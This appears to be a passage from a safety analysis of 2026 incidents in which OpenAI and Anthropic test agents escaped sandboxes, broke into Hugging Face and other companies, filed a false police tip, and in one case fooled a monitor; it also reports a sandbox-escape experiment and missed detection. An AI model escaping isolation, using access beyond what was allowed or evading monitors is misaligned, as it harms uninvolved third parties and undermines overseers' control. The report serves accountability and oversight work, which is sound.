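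Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* reports that the company ended the automated process and added a validation step for future tests. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

This agent was not trying to hack anything, and it ran on a small model that Anthropic already sold to the public. A rule requiring human approval before the agent submitted a form on a third party's website would have covered this case. The exercise might also have worked with saved copies of web pages instead of live websites. Because even a weak model can fill in a form, companies that reserve their strictest controls for their most capable models could miss incidents like this.

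### Time to detection

The delays were long compared with how fast agents work. The delays in the table start at the harmful action, not the earlier warnings.

| Incident | Who discovered it | Action to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents | 9 days | Same day |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents, April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months | 3 days |
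| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Anthropic, while preparing material for METR | About seven months | No date given |
| False police tip, 18 July | Anthropic | 72 days | 9 days |

Anthropic at first reached only two of the three companies, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Waiting for a warning from Anthropic could not have protected them, because the intrusion had ended months earlier.

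The search that found the first three incidents took about two days, although the oldest was from April. Regular searches of the same records could have found it much sooner without new technology. Delay matters because a faulty process may repeat its mistake. If an automated test caused one harmful action a week and the company took 72 days to notice, about ten would already have occurred.

OpenAI and Anthropic contacted most of those affected fairly soon after discovering the incidents. The exception was the police tip, which Anthropic took nine days to report even though it had identified the public body and the false statement. That delay was short compared with the 72 days before discovery, but a working contact procedure should have prevented most of it.

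### Before and after

The two companies have since added controls that cover most of the gaps. The last column is based on their own descriptions.

| Control | What the assessment requires | In place before | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A seal that staff test before the first run and after every change | OpenAI: containers that shared a package server. Anthropic: a supposedly sealed environment with an open connection | OpenAI: stronger sandboxes, no package server and outbound traffic blocked by default. Anthropic: checks before each evaluation and, from October, no live internet |
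| Layers | Several controls that one fault can't defeat | OpenAI: several, with a common way around them. Anthropic: largely one | OpenAI: separate barriers around the sandbox and network. Anthropic: a written scope, a live monitor and a harder sandbox |
| Real-time monitoring | A monitor that can block actions, and a stop when nobody answers | OpenAI: security alerts, but staff let the test continue. Anthropic: live monitoring of only some high-risk tests | OpenAI: closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, and a pause if staff can't clear a serious alert. Anthropic: automatic blocking in high-risk tests |
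| Internal use and outside testers | The same assessment wherever the agent runs | OpenAI: product safeguards absent from the test. Anthropic: evaluations largely overlooked, especially those by outside testers | OpenAI: a separate decision before each workload restarts. Anthropic: later review of most internal use of frontier agents, and common practices for testers |
| Time to detection | Soon enough to stop the agent | Days to months | OpenAI: a target of 30 minutes for an alert. Anthropic: immediate blocking where the live monitor runs |
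| Notice to those affected | A named person who must find and tell them | OpenAI: same day once identified. Anthropic: three to nine days where dates are known | OpenAI: a central incident process. Anthropic: an emergency process of this kind is not among its announced changes |

During the September network fault, OpenAI's monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes. In July, OpenAI took 12 days after the agents regained internet access to connect them with the break-in. Recognising an escape is easier than tracing an attack on another company, but that alone doesn't explain such a large difference.

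Anthropic later published an experiment called Siren, which tested the models themselves. Its researchers deliberately left a weakness in 26 kinds of sandbox, placed something useful outside, and gave six models ordinary maintenance tasks. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, a French news article, reports that the newest models misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5. But the newest models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, and the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from that suspicion.

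Siren also tested two simple controls that would have been useful in July. A description of the sandbox and six written rules reduced escapes by 68% to 96%, depending on the model. A tool for reporting a weakness to the people running the sandbox reduced escapes by 7 to 33 percentage points. The reporting tool is relevant to the January incident, in which the model had tried to abort its task. An agent needs a reliable way to stop and ask for help, which the eight minimum controls don't explicitly require.

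Even with written rules, Mythos 5 left its sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios. The rules would have been worth adding before July, but only alongside a tested network boundary.

Some gaps may remain. Anthropic's expanded monitoring covers most "internal frontier agentic usage", which might not include a small model like Haiku 4.5. The company is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, which suggests that this was still possible in August.

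### What the companies knew beforehand

Hindsight makes it easy to blame people for missing a warning, so to judge them fairly, we have to consider what they could have known at the time and whether a reasonable precaution depended on predicting the exact accident.

Anthropic knew that its models might take unauthorised action and that a capable one could get out of a sandbox. According to NDTV, its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 described the model sending unauthorised emails to complete tasks and aggressively acquiring authentication tokens, which can give access to computer systems. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) describes Anthropic's April report that Mythos Preview had escaped a sandbox when told to try, then gone beyond its instructions by posting details on public websites.

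Outsiders had warned Anthropic too. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the company's risk report on Opus 4.6 and suspected that there were "other similar behaviors that have not yet been detected". It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

An early version of the same model had already broken into outside systems in January, though nobody discovered this until August. The break-in happened in a test and was far from a catastrophe, so it might not have changed METR's overall conclusion, but it would have been important evidence about how the model behaved. When a company doesn't search its records, an assessor can wrongly conclude that no incidents occurred.

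These warnings didn't show that Irregular's environment was connected to the internet. But someone only had to check that an environment described as offline really was, which didn't require Anthropic to foresee a false software package or an attack on a company because of its name. That check makes sense even if the model is perfectly well behaved, so it is a weak defence to say that the need for it is clear only in hindsight.

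Anthropic has a better defence for some of the behaviour inside the tests, because it had never run an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of the real world. It also hadn't anticipated that a model's faulty reasoning would also persuade a monitor.

In early May, OpenAI's staff could reasonably have failed to imagine such an attack, but that defence becomes weaker as the dates get closer to the break-in. The agents used previously unknown flaws in the package server and cooperated on a scale that surprised specialists. One of the independent investigators titled an essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and called the attack a major warning shot. OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

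The decision on 27 June is harder to judge. The alert came from a test of hacking ability, where suspicious activity is normal, and the person on call may have correctly dismissed many similar alerts. A monitor with a written list of permitted targets could have distinguished legitimate hacking from activity outside the exercise. Without one, staff had to make that distinction themselves, but they had already seen that the agents were using the package server to get around the network.

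By 5 July, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a server outside their sandboxes. To justify restarting the tests two days later, it needed much stronger evidence than the closure of the known routes. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. This criticism relies on information that OpenAI had before the harm occurred.

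### How limited the damage was

The companies can fairly say the damage was limited. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products. Anthropic found that its models stayed focused on their assigned exercises and did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide evidence. It said the police tip and the related cases had "minimal real-world impact". None of these incidents came close to the catastrophic harms that most frontier safety policies cover.

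The incidents still harmed other companies. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Anthropic's models took data from companies that had nothing to do with its tests. These losses count under the standard, even if they are small next to a catastrophe, because the affected companies never agreed to take part.

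Other people's controls also limited the damage. The public registry that hosted the harmful package removed it automatically after about an hour. Hugging Face had replaced two stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it, and a spam filter kept the false tip from reaching investigators. An AI company can't count such protection as its own unless it has tested that protection and knows that every outsider its agents might reach has something similar.

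Luck probably helped as well. When Anthropic reran its research model from different points in the incident, the model continued the attack in most cases. Stopping once is therefore poor evidence that it would usually stop. A risk assessment should consider what could plausibly have happened, especially when the agent itself chose the target.

The companies also argue that finding and disclosing incidents is part of a working safety system. Anthropic has the stronger claim, because it voluntarily disclosed three incidents that the companies it could reach hadn't noticed, and it stopped its tests on the first day of the search. OpenAI had less choice about going public, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and was investigating it.

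Still, neither company's routine procedures found the problem in time. Anthropic searched because OpenAI's agents had attacked someone else, and OpenAI's investigation drew on evidence from the victim. Prompt disclosure is a good response once prevention and detection have failed, but it doesn't make up for those failures.

### Why companies that investigate can look worse

Suppose two companies each had ten incidents in a year. The first reads every transcript and recognises nine of the incidents. The second reads a random 5% of its transcripts and, if each incident is in a different transcript, has about a 60% chance of finding none. If it finds none, the public would see nine incidents at the first company and none at the second, although their agents behaved equally badly.

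The number of disclosures is therefore a poor way to rank companies or estimate how common the problem is. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's commentary *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* similarly argued that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures are further evidence of a wider problem, but they can't show how common it is at a company that hasn't published the results of a search for it.

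On 31 August, METR (2026) announced that a scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The scan was preliminary and METR carried it out itself, but reporting that a search found nothing is still much more informative than publishing nothing, because readers know the search was done. METR also disclosed two attempts by outside attackers to get into its systems.

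Anthropic gave more detail about its search of 481 million transcripts, saying that a first automated stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review. Readers can therefore ask what the filter might have missed and whether another AI model is a suitable judge. The later discovery of the police tip doesn't contradict the result, because the search ruled out only further cases as serious as the four break-ins.

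To compare companies fairly, outsiders would need to know how many runs each company had, what share it searched, how it searched them and what it counted as an incident. They would also need an independent check of some transcripts that the company had classified as harmless. Without this information, a customer who penalizes companies for disclosed incidents will sometimes reward the one with weaker monitoring. A legal duty to disclose incidents could have the same effect unless companies also have a duty to look for them.
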